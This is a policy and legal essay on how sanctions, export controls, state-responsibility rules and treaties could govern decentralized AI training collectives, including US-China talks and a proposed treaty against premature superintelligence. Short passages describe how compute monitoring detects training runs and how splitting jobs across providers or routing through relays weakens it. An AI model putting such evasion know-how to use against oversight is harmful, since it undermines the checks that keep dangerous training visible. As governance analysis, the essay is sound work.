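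The Harvard Law Review discusses whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question into a model on its servers and gets a reply. The case for calling it an export is much stronger in a decentralized run, because a DiLoCo node abroad receives the weights themselves. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. If Nous Research received a similar letter during a run on Psyche, it would have to exclude every foreign contributor or stop the run. It could withhold the next version of the weights but could not recall copies already on contributors' disks.

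An order of this kind would have to come before the weights are released, because public weights are generally outside the regulations that authorize the letters. Khawam argues that export controls can still work against open models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control when they publish. Such an order is harder to use against a leaderless run even before publication, since there is no company to send the letter to. The government could notify any maintainers it can identify, or write a general rule.

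### European and Chinese rules

EU sanctions bind EU citizens everywhere, companies formed under a member state's law, and any business done in the EU. They forbid making funds or other economic resources available to listed persons, directly or indirectly, and reward tokens would almost certainly count. The EU has also restricted many services to Russia, and in October 2025 it added some AI and high-performance computing services to those restrictions.

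The main difference between EU and American sanctions is that the EU does not hold people liable if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were committing a violation. A German coordinator that unknowingly paid a listed person would therefore have a defense that an American one lacks, though ignoring obvious warning signs would undermine it. EU export controls, like American ones, exempt technology in the public domain.

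In October 2026, China published a draft list of AI technologies whose export it would restrict. The draft exempts technology already public through open source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open source exports. Groups that build on published Chinese models, as Prime Intellect and Nous Research did, should therefore be able to continue. But if a company in Shanghai helped to train an unreleased model in a restricted category, sending its updates to foreign nodes might be an export.

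### Screening contributors

No American rule requires a training collective to run a particular set of checks, but OFAC considers the quality of a company's screening when it sets a penalty. Its 2021 guidance for digital-asset firms recommends checking customers' identities, locations and transactions. The table compares what the two kinds of run can do.

| Check | Permissioned run | Permissionless run | Cost in openness |
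|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the connection | Before admission and throughout the run | Automatic, wherever nodes connect | Shuts out everyone in an embargoed place, whatever their views |
| Payment address against OFAC's list | Yes | Yes, if someone controls the payments or admission | Small |
| Name against sanctions lists | Yes, with identity documents | Only if the run collects names | Ends pseudonymous participation |
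| Company ownership | Yes, with documents | Rarely | Delays firms and turns away those with incomplete records |
| Nationality | Yes, with documents | No | Excludes people because of their citizenship |

The coordinator of a permissioned run can make all five checks, and at present numbers the work is manageable. At 15 minutes per applicant, checking the 612 internet addresses used in attempts to join Pluralis-8B would take about 150 hours. The coordinator would then hold a file of identity documents that hackers might try to steal or a court could order it to hand over. Some contributors would rather not join on those terms.

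A permissionless run can automate the first two checks and admit anyone who passes, without collecting any other information about them. These checks miss a listed person who joins from an unrestricted country and uses an address that OFAC has not published. An American coordinator could still be liable for paying that person, although having run the checks should reduce the penalty. Covenant-72B's contributors also needed storage accounts at Cloudflare, which has its own duties under American sanctions. That adds some protection, but a storage company has no reason to check who owns the server behind an account.

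Nationality checks would change these projects most. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls to verify users' nationality. If American developers had to check the nationality of everyone who received unpublished weights, an American coordinator could no longer run permissionless DiLoCo training. Location and list checks are much less disruptive because they leave the run open to most of the world.

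In a leaderless run, no one has the job of screening participants. The maintainers could build location and address checks into the software, but anyone could run a version without them. An American maintainer who regularly accepted updates from an embargoed country could be personally liable. An American contributor whose node only exchanged data with other nodes might also be liable, despite having no way to find out who operated those nodes.

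## When a state answers for private training on its territory

Sanctions and export controls bind the people and companies in a training run, but a country harmed by the finished model may prefer to make a claim against another state. It could argue that the training counts as that state's own act, which is rarely true of a private run. It could also argue that the state failed in its duty to take reasonable steps against harm coming from its territory. That argument is more likely to succeed, although governments disagree about whether the duty extends to computing.

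### When private conduct counts as a state's own

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility. International courts rely on them heavily, although they are not a treaty. Their rules on attribution determine whose conduct counts as a state's. Four of these rules matter most for a training run.

| Rule | When conduct counts as the state's | Example in a training run |
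|---|---|---|
| State organs (Article 4) | Part of the government acts | A defense ministry's computing center runs nodes |
| Delegated authority (Article 5) | A body uses governmental powers that national law gives it | A foundation licenses AI developers under a statute |
| Instructions, direction or control (Article 8) | Private people do something the state ordered or controlled | An intelligence agency has a coordinator train a model to break into foreign networks |
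| Adoption (Article 11) | The state acknowledges private conduct and makes it its own | A government takes over a run as an official project |

A state does not answer for what people do merely because they are its citizens or live on its territory. According to the commentary in the United Nations edition of the articles, this rule limits responsibility to what the state does as an organization and respects the independence of people acting on their own account.

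Delegated authority is a narrow category. A private railway company acts for the state when its guards use police powers, but not when it sells tickets, and training a model is more like selling tickets. State ownership isn't enough by itself to make a company's conduct the state's. If a state-owned telephone company lent servers to a training run, international law would normally treat the company as separate from the government.

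The best-known case of a state adopting private conduct as its own began in November 1979, when militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held in 1980 that the seizure was not at first an act of Iran, but that the occupation became one when Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and the authorities decided to continue it. Praise alone is not enough, so a president who congratulated a collective on its model would not make the training an act of the state.

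A government that downloads the finished weights presumably doesn't adopt the training as its own conduct, but it is responsible for how it uses the model. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* also considers responsibility before deployment, when a state develops or acquires an AI system without ensuring that it complies with international law.

### How much control is enough

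Article 8 covers groups without legal personality, so it could apply to a leaderless training run even if no company is involved. The main difficulty is proving that the state controlled the group.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ held the United States responsible for financing, training and arming the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses of civilians, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

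In *Tadić* (1999), the appeals judges of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought this test too strict for organized armed groups. They required only "overall control", meaning that a state pays for or equips a group and also helps to plan or supervise its operations, even if it doesn't order each act. But the judges still required specific instructions for individuals and loosely organized groups, so the looser test might not cover a leaderless training run.

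The ICJ returned to the question in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. Serbia had paid and supplied these forces, but the court kept the effective control test and found that the killings were not Serbia's acts. It accepted that overall control might be suitable for deciding whether a war was international, which had been the issue in *Tadić*.

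Suppose a ministry pays for 60% of a run's computing. Under *Nicaragua*, that would not make the run attributable to the state, since the contras' heavy dependence on American money did not make their conduct attributable to the United States. If ministry officials helped choose the data and supervise the training, the ministry might have overall control of an organized collective. It would have effective control only if it controlled the particular conduct that broke international law, such as using the model to attack another country's power grid.

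If government staff ran state-supplied chips, the staff's work would be the state's own act, but the coordinator's decision to publish the model would not. A ministry that only handed over the chips would be in much the same position as one that gave money.

Even if the training were attributed to the state, the claimant would still have to identify an obligation that the state had broken, because no general rule of international law forbids training a model. No public evidence shows a government directing any of the runs described so far.

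### A state's duty to prevent harm

A state can be responsible for failing to prevent private conduct even when the conduct itself is not legally its own. In the Tehran case, Iran had broken its obligations before Khomeini endorsed the embassy's seizure, because it had done nothing to protect the embassy. In the Bosnian case, Serbia was responsible for failing to use its influence to prevent genocide, though not for committing it. Courts judge such failures by a standard of due diligence.

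An early case concerned a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulfur fumes damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible and imposed controls on the smelter. The tribunal limited such responsibility to cases "of serious consequence" in which clear and convincing evidence established the injury.

The next case began in October 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but concluded in 1949 that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, and that Albania should therefore have warned the ships. The court held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

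*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), draws two conditions from these rulings. The state must know of or anticipate the risk, and it must have some power over its source. The presence of a harmful activity on its territory does not by itself prove that the state knew.

The fullest recent account of the duty is the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), an advisory opinion, which is authoritative but not binding. The judges described several features that could also matter for AI:

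- The duty is one of conduct. A state must use the means reasonably available to it, but it does not guarantee success.
- Those means include laws, monitoring and enforcement against private companies. If a state fails to regulate them, the omission is its own, and nobody has to attribute the companies' conduct to it.
- The duty becomes more demanding as harm becomes more likely or more serious. Scientific uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring plausible signs of danger.
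- Richer and more capable states must do more.

### Whether the duty extends to computing

The climate opinion concerns the environment, and a model that helps criminals attack banks does no obvious environmental damage. A claimant would have to rely on the broader principle from the Corfu Channel case, whose application to computers is disputed.

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that a state should not knowingly let anyone on its territory break international law by computer, but called this a voluntary norm. According to UNIDIR, the group's 2021 successor added that a state counts as knowing about an act if it is aware of it or has received notice in good faith. A state does not have to monitor everything that happens on its networks.

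Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada have described due diligence online as part of these voluntary norms, according to CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, an entry in a legal guide from a NATO-associated cyber defense center. The guide itself treats the duty as binding. In *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, Coco and de Souza Dias see a patchwork of existing obligations to protect others, each requiring diligent behavior, rather than one special rule for cyberspace or no duty at all. They extended the subject to AI in a later handbook chapter, *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2023).

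The International Law Commission took up the general question of due diligence in 2025, and its *Due diligence in international law* (2026) lists the project as work in progress. Penelope Ridings, who leads the project, told European legal advisers that the concept is often unclear in content and scope (Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*). In a later lecture, she said that scholars once saw due diligence as a duty in its own right but now tend to see it as a standard attached to other duties (Ridings (2026), in *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*). On the newer view, a country harmed by a model would first have to find another duty, such as one to prevent serious cross-border harm, and then show that that duty covers AI.

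Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, urges fellow commission members to be careful about turning environmental rules into general ones. The warning applies to any argument that treats AI training like pollution, because pollution does damage without any further human act, whereas a published model usually does damage because someone later misuses it.

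The states that call the duty voluntary have a point about the experts' wording, but the Corfu Channel ruling did not depend on the weapon being a mine. It would be odd if a government could lawfully and knowingly ignore preparations for a devastating attack on its neighbor because the attackers were using computers. The general duty therefore probably applies to serious harm done by computer, though it is much less certain how early in a model's development the duty begins.

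### A run with nodes in twenty countries

Suppose the duty does bind, and 500 equal nodes in twenty countries are training a model. The coordinator is a company in country A, and three maintainers live in countries B, C and D. Halfway through the run, tests show that the model gives criminals substantial help in disabling hospital networks, and the coordinator still plans to publish it.

| Country | Share of computing | What its government probably knows | What it could do |
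|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26% (130 nodes) | That the run exists, and perhaps the test results | Order the company to halt the run and withhold the weights |
| B, C and D | 14% each (70 nodes) | Little, unless the maintainers are well known | Order its maintainer to stop work and disconnect local nodes |
| The other sixteen | 2% each (10 nodes) | Probably nothing | Disconnect ten nodes, once it has their addresses |

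Country A has the clearest duty, because its government could learn of the run from the company's own announcements and has power over the only party able to stop everything. Due diligence has long included the vigilance expected of good government, which counts against a defence that A never saw the test results. Oyarzábal wants the commission to examine more closely what a state "ought to have known". Without such a standard, a government could protect itself by not looking. The defence would be weak if A's law required developers to report such results and nobody read the reports.

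The sixteen countries with ten nodes each are in a different position until someone notifies them. A threatened state could do so by sending each government the test results and the addresses of its local nodes. Each country would then have to investigate and take whatever steps it reasonably could. If its police had no legal power to disconnect the machines, it might have to seek that power through legislation, since legislating is one of the means available to a state. A poor country with few technical staff would have to do less than a rich one.

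Luo (2026) proposes that states meet this kind of duty through cloud and computing providers, which can identify customers, keep records and cut off access in defined cases. That would work for rented servers but would do little about a gaming graphics card in somebody's home, where the government would have to go through the internet provider or the owner.

A 2% share does not seem small enough to remove the duty. In its climate opinion, the ICJ rejected the argument that nobody has a duty to prevent a harm with many contributors, even when each contribution would be insignificant alone. The court had earlier held in the Bosnian case that a state can't excuse inaction by proving that its own efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded.

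If one of the sixteen states disconnected its nodes, a run with 100 days left would take 100 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 102 days. If all sixteen did so, it would take 100 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 147 days, which would give A more time to act. If the run had no leader, every government would depend on the others.

The comparison with climate change is limited because the ICJ could rely on a scientific panel whose findings on climate risk states broadly accept, and no body has the same standing on the risks of AI. A resolution by the Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, counts a low probability of disastrous impact as a risk that states must address. A very dangerous model might pose such a risk, but the resolution covers only environmental harm in areas beyond national jurisdiction. For an ordinary model like Covenant-72B, a state hosting 2% of the training would probably owe other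 states nothing.

Even a state that broke the duty might not have to pay compensation. According to the International Court of Justice, a claimant can establish a breach without showing damage, but compensation requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury. In the Bosnian case, the court ordered no compensation for the failure to prevent genocide because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia's efforts would have averted it. The remedy was a declaration that Serbia had broken the duty.

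A country with ten nodes could easily make the same argument, since acting would have delayed the run by only two days. Country A would find it harder, because an order to the company would probably have kept the weights private. It could still point to the criminals who attacked the hospitals, and a court might divide the responsibility among several states. The injured country would also need a court able to hear the claim, and the ICJ can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

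## Whether any government could commit on a collective's behalf

A country that fears a dangerous model would rather prevent it than claim compensation afterward, so it may seek an agreement with other states. Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody should train a model above a certain size. What either government could promise about a decentralized collective would depend on the wording:

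- "The collective will stay below the limit." A government can't speak for a private group without the group's authority. Prime Intellect could make this promise for itself, as seven American AI companies did when they gave the White House voluntary safety commitments in July 2023. A leaderless group has nobody who could make the promise or authorize a government to make it.
- "We will ban such training and enforce the ban." This concerns the government's own conduct, and any state can promise it for the people, companies and machines under its jurisdiction.
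- "Nobody will train such a model." A state can sign this guarantee but can't be sure of keeping it, and it would be in breach even if it had done everything possible.

Treaties about private conduct mostly contain promises to regulate. A few also make states pay when regulation fails, which comes close to a guarantee.

### How a treaty reaches a contributor

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the rule that a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so an agreement between the United States and China would not oblige Germany to disconnect any nodes. Treaties also rarely bind private people directly. International law makes individuals answerable for a few crimes, such as genocide, but training a model is not one of them. A contributor in Ohio would have to obey the agreement only if an American statute, regulation or order put it into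 effect.

A state can't excuse a breach by pointing to its own law, so a government that makes a promise before its legislature has acted risks breaking it. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexican nationals whom the police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that neither the international judgment nor the president's instruction bound Texas, because Congress had not made the obligation part of domestic law. Texas executed José Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of its obligation.

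A US president could make an AI agreement without the Senate's consent, but would probably need Congress to carry it out. Existing sanctions and export powers cover dealings with foreigners, but they give the president no clear authority to stop an American company from training a model at home with American contributors.

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, limits what Congress could do, and a treaty can't override it. The main precedents concern computer code:

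- In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a mathematician to get a license before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision.
- In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, but said the government could still regulate what the code does if it had a substantial reason.
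- In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order was aimed at the program's function.

Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code, which programmers write partly for other people to read. But a ban on publishing weights would still restrict a researcher's ability to share work, and no court has settled whether they are protected. A limit on training would be easier to defend because it regulates the operation of machines. In a DiLoCo run, however, the nodes send one another updates throughout training. A court would probably treat those updates as part of the machines' operation, but a collective that published every checkpoint would have a better argument that the limit restricts its speech.

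### Four ways to bind private actors through states

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for their private companies' activities in space as well as their own, and requires them to provide "authorization and continuing supervision". In January 2018 the American startup Swarm Technologies launched four small satellites on an Indian rocket after the US communications regulator had refused permission. The launch took place abroad, but the company was American, and it paid $900,000 to settle the case.

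A similar treaty for AI would require each state to license the training runs that its companies coordinate. It would also avoid the usual problem of attributing private conduct to a state, because each state would have agreed in advance to accept responsibility for that conduct.

The 1972 Liability Convention also requires launching states to pay for damage their space objects cause. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If several states qualify, each is liable for the full damage, and one that pays can seek contributions from the others. For damage on the ground, the victim doesn't have to prove fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million.

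Applied to a training run, this rule would make every country that hosted nodes liable. If a model caused $1 billion of damage, the victim's government could collect all of it from a country that had hosted 2% of the computing. That country would then have to recover $980 million from the others, assuming they divided the cost by computing share. Few governments would accept this risk over their residents' gaming cards, and those that did might ban residents from joining. Rocket launches are also rare and easy to see.

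The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, soon after investigators exposed the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network for selling nuclear technology. It requires every UN member to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials. Unlike a treaty, it binds countries that never agreed to it. To adopt such a resolution, the Council needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members, which include the United States and China.

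A resolution on AI could therefore close the gap left by a two-power treaty, if Russia, Britain and France did not object. It would also readily cover collectives, and perhaps single them out unfairly. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as one acting without a state's lawful authority. If a resolution on AI used the same definition, governments could license their favored companies to train very large models while outlawing a collective that did the same thing.

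Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to make the treaty's prohibitions criminal offenses for everyone on its territory and for its own nationals anywhere in the world. A similar rule in a treaty on AI training would still apply to a German maintainer who moved to a country outside that treaty, though Germany could not enforce it there alone.

American experience with this convention shows that an implementing law can come late and leave its scope unclear. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997 but did not pass the main implementing law until October 1998. Prosecutors later used that law against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritating chemicals on the door handles and mailbox of her husband's lover. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly intended the law to cover such a local crime. A law against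 dangerous training would need to state plainly whether it covered someone who contributed one graphics card.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 founded in 1989, sets non-binding standards for fighting money laundering. It inspects countries and publishes lists of those with weak controls. Being listed can make it harder and more expensive for a country to deal with foreign banks, so even governments that had no part in writing the standards have a reason to follow them.

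In 2018 and 2019 the FATF extended its standards to cryptocurrency exchanges and similar firms, which must identify their customers and pass on information about the sender and recipient of larger transfers. Its 2021 guidance added that people with "control or sufficient influence" over a financial service may be covered even if the service appears decentralized. A comparable standard for training runs could cover whoever held the upgrade keys or wrote the scoring software. It could also require cloud companies to identify large customers and tell one another when a customer split a job between them.

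This approach needs no treaty and could start with a few countries, but progress would probably be slow. In 2025 the FATF rated only 40 of 138 assessed jurisdictions as largely compliant with its cryptocurrency standard. The approach also works through businesses, so it would miss a leaderless training run on privately owned machines that paid nobody.

The FATF's method seems the most practical for the runs that exist today, since almost all of them depend on companies. A Security Council resolution would cover more countries, but the great powers would first have to agree on what to ban.

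### US–China talks in late 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI risks but have not agreed to limit training. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that, at the Beijing summit in May 2026, the American side announced a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to make sure such actors "don't get a hold of these models".

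That wording concerns people who obtain a model from somebody else. A collective that trains its own model poses a different problem, which none of the public statements from the talks mentions.

In September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to the White House, both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American version announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz,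 2026) gives November as the deadline for the next exchange.

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting, he announced an agreement that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement concerns military conduct and does not affect private training.

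Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips among the unresolved disputes. The leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

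*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) supports the talks but recommends keeping them to a regular exchange between technical experts, with no bargaining and no binding treaty. It points to 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither made this depend on the other's consent. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst quoted in the paper, hopes for more and thinks the governments could define red lines on several dangers, including the use of AI by third parties and non-state actors.

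MacCarthy and Schonander would let the experts discuss how to make open models safer, but they oppose US pressure on China to restrict them. They argue that China would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry, and that the United States itself encourages open models. Their advice may keep the talks going, but it leaves out restrictions on open models, the subject that matters most for collectives, since Prime Intellect and Nous Research both built on open Chinese models.

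Even an ambitious agreement would need officials able to carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" if no agencies can evaluate models and set thresholds.

### A draft treaty that covers collectives

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a much stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) a threat to human survival. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first Executive Council.

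The proposed treaty would require each party to prohibit and prevent dangerous AI development "within their borders and jurisdictions", whoever carried it out. Governments would not make commitments on behalf of private developers. A collective that exceeded the limits without authorization would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so it could not defend itself by saying it meant no harm.

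The most important clause for collectives is the definition of a chip cluster. The treaty would allow clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips only in monitored facilities. Chips would count as one cluster if any of these conditions applied:

- They are in the same place.
- The links between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

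Sixty home nodes with 100 Mbps connections would have a combined bandwidth of only 6 gigabits per second, but the third condition would still make them a single cluster. Pluralis-8B, with the power of about 40 H100s, would be well over the limit, although each gaming card was far below it. A single Covenant-72B node would exceed the limit because its eight B200 chips perform 18,000 trillion operations per second, compared with about 15,800 trillion for 16 H100s.

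The limit is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile. If 16 H100s ran at half their maximum speed, reaching the proposed ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would take

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶ × 0.5) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or four years

A group could still carry out a run like Covenant-72B, but only with official approval, in monitored facilities and with methods from an approved list. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes the treaty harder to verify. Work on training over slow connections would presumably be an early candidate, and restricting it would put much of the research behind decentralized training off limits.

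Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and could face sanctions. If those measures failed, members could take further steps to disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement and propose reaching it in stages.

### What each government could deliver

The table assumes that both powers had agreed on a limit and passed the necessary laws.

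| Run | Washington alone | With Beijing | With other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-led | Stop an American company's run anywhere in the world | Stop Chinese coordinators | Prevent a company from moving abroad to escape the limit |
| Foundation-and-token | Act against American developers, investors, storage firms and exchanges | Disconnect nodes in China and stop developers there | Reach a foundation in Switzerland or the Cayman Islands, and foreign exchanges |
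| Leaderless | Disconnect American nodes, prosecute maintainers it can identify and restrict chip exports | Do the same in China and limit the supply of Chinese chips | Disconnect the remaining nodes |

The US government could keep most of its promise about today's company-led runs without other countries' help, because Prime Intellect and Nous Research are American. Its control over chips also gives it influence abroad, but it shares that control with Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands, where the company that makes the machines for printing them is based.

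China's cooperation would matter more as its chip industry grows. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips that the United States allows them to buy, because China was trying to develop its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". If they catch up, a collective could buy hardware that American export rules don't cover.

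China could also ask its companies to stop publishing their strongest weights. This would affect all three types of run, but only for future models.

A leaderless training run with nodes in 20 countries would be the hardest test of the agreement. The two powers could press the other 18 governments to act, but under ordinary treaty law they could not make commitments on those governments' behalf.

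### The argument that a two-power agreement is futile

Skeptics can use decentralized training to argue against any agreement between Washington and Beijing. Their argument has four premises:

1. Collectives will be able to train models dangerous enough to defeat the agreement's purpose.
2. The two governments can't detect or stop such runs.
3. If American and Chinese companies stop, collectives will carry on and overtake them.
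4. An agreement that some developers can escape is not worth making.

**Scale.** Today's decentralized runs use thousands of times less compute than the frontier, so the claim about dangerous models is a forecast. But an agreement would change the forecast, because a frozen frontier is easier to reach. If the gap is 6,000-fold and collectives return to 20-fold annual growth, they would need

log 6,000 ÷ log 20 ≈ 2.9 years

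to reach a frontier that stood still. With fivefold growth, they would need 5.4 years. Better algorithms would shorten the wait, since Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year.

These calculations assume that collectives could still get chips and learn about new methods. An agreement strict enough to halt the leading companies would probably restrict both, so decentralized runs would be unlikely to keep growing at their old rate.

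The technical evidence on detection partly supports the skeptics. Software can tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when cloud companies cooperate, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but the accuracy falls when a developer splits a run between providers. Chips that securely count their own operations would help, but they would take up to four years to develop and another four to become common. Transformer adds that reinforcement learning may make monitoring harder, because it doesn't require the large sites and fiber-optic links that authorities can look for.

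An intelligence agency could join a permissionless training run. In a peer-to-peer network, its node could record the internet addresses of the machines it exchanged updates with. Governments would then know where many of the machines were, even if they needed other countries' help to disconnect them. Contributors could hide behind relays, but these would slow the training, and the unusual traffic might reveal the nodes.

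Collectives would not necessarily replace the companies under a ban. Contributors to a large run want payment, and an agreement could bar exchanges from trading the tokens they are paid in. Collectives would also lose their supply of new base models. But a ban might drive skilled researchers out of the leading companies, and some might join a collective. That could matter more than an increase in volunteers with gaming cards, since decentralized projects have few experienced developers.

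Most agreements are useful even though some people escape them. Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and North Korea left. They argue that superintelligence is different because one escape could kill everyone. On that view, a single successful collective would defeat the agreement. For people who worry mainly about cyberattacks or other serious but limited harm, having fewer dangerous models, or having them later, would still be a benefit.

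Scher and colleagues still don't conclude that an agreement would be futile. They estimate that a halt by two powers without worldwide enforcement would hold only until the next-closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years, so they propose including other countries. That developer is more likely to be a company or government with its own data centers than a collective spread over the internet. The skeptics therefore have a good reason to want more countries in the agreement, but for now decentralized training does little to strengthen that reason.

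### The case for leaving collectives free

Some people think that binding these groups would remove a safeguard against concentrated power. Pluralis Research argues in its founding statement that open AI currently depends on rich companies giving their weights away. It also argues that falling prices cannot be relied on to keep the market competitive, since kerosene fell from 26 cents a gallon to 5 cents over thirty years while Standard Oil became a monopoly. It warns that if a few companies controlled AI that could replace much office work, they would have enormous power over everyone else. Pluralis wants contributors to train frontier models together, own them jointly and guarantee access to everyone.

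A strict treaty would make this concern more pressing. Under one proposed treaty, two governments would initially control the council that decides who may train large models, and officials would track both chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues, who proposed it, admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these measures, but they consider the present course more dangerous because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. A reader who distrusts both governments could accept that prediction and still prefer many independent developers to either outcome.

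A collective that could compete with the leading companies could also cause the same kinds of harm. Joint ownership changes who profits from a model and who decides how to run it, but doesn't make the model less useful to a criminal. Pluralis can't avoid this problem by staying small, since its stated aim is to surpass frontier models.

The Decentralization Research Center, which plans to publish policy recommendations in 2027, makes a more limited case in its October 2026 report. It finds that most alternatives to concentrated AI lie outside the safety debate, which concerns a few frontier systems. That finding is a good reason not to burden small projects with rules meant for the largest models, but it doesn't justify exempting a collective that reaches the frontier.

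An agreement could respect this distinction by leaving small runs alone and offering large ones a license on the same terms companies get. The 16-chip limit would be hard to reconcile with this, because it would require even a single Covenant-72B node to be in a monitored facility.
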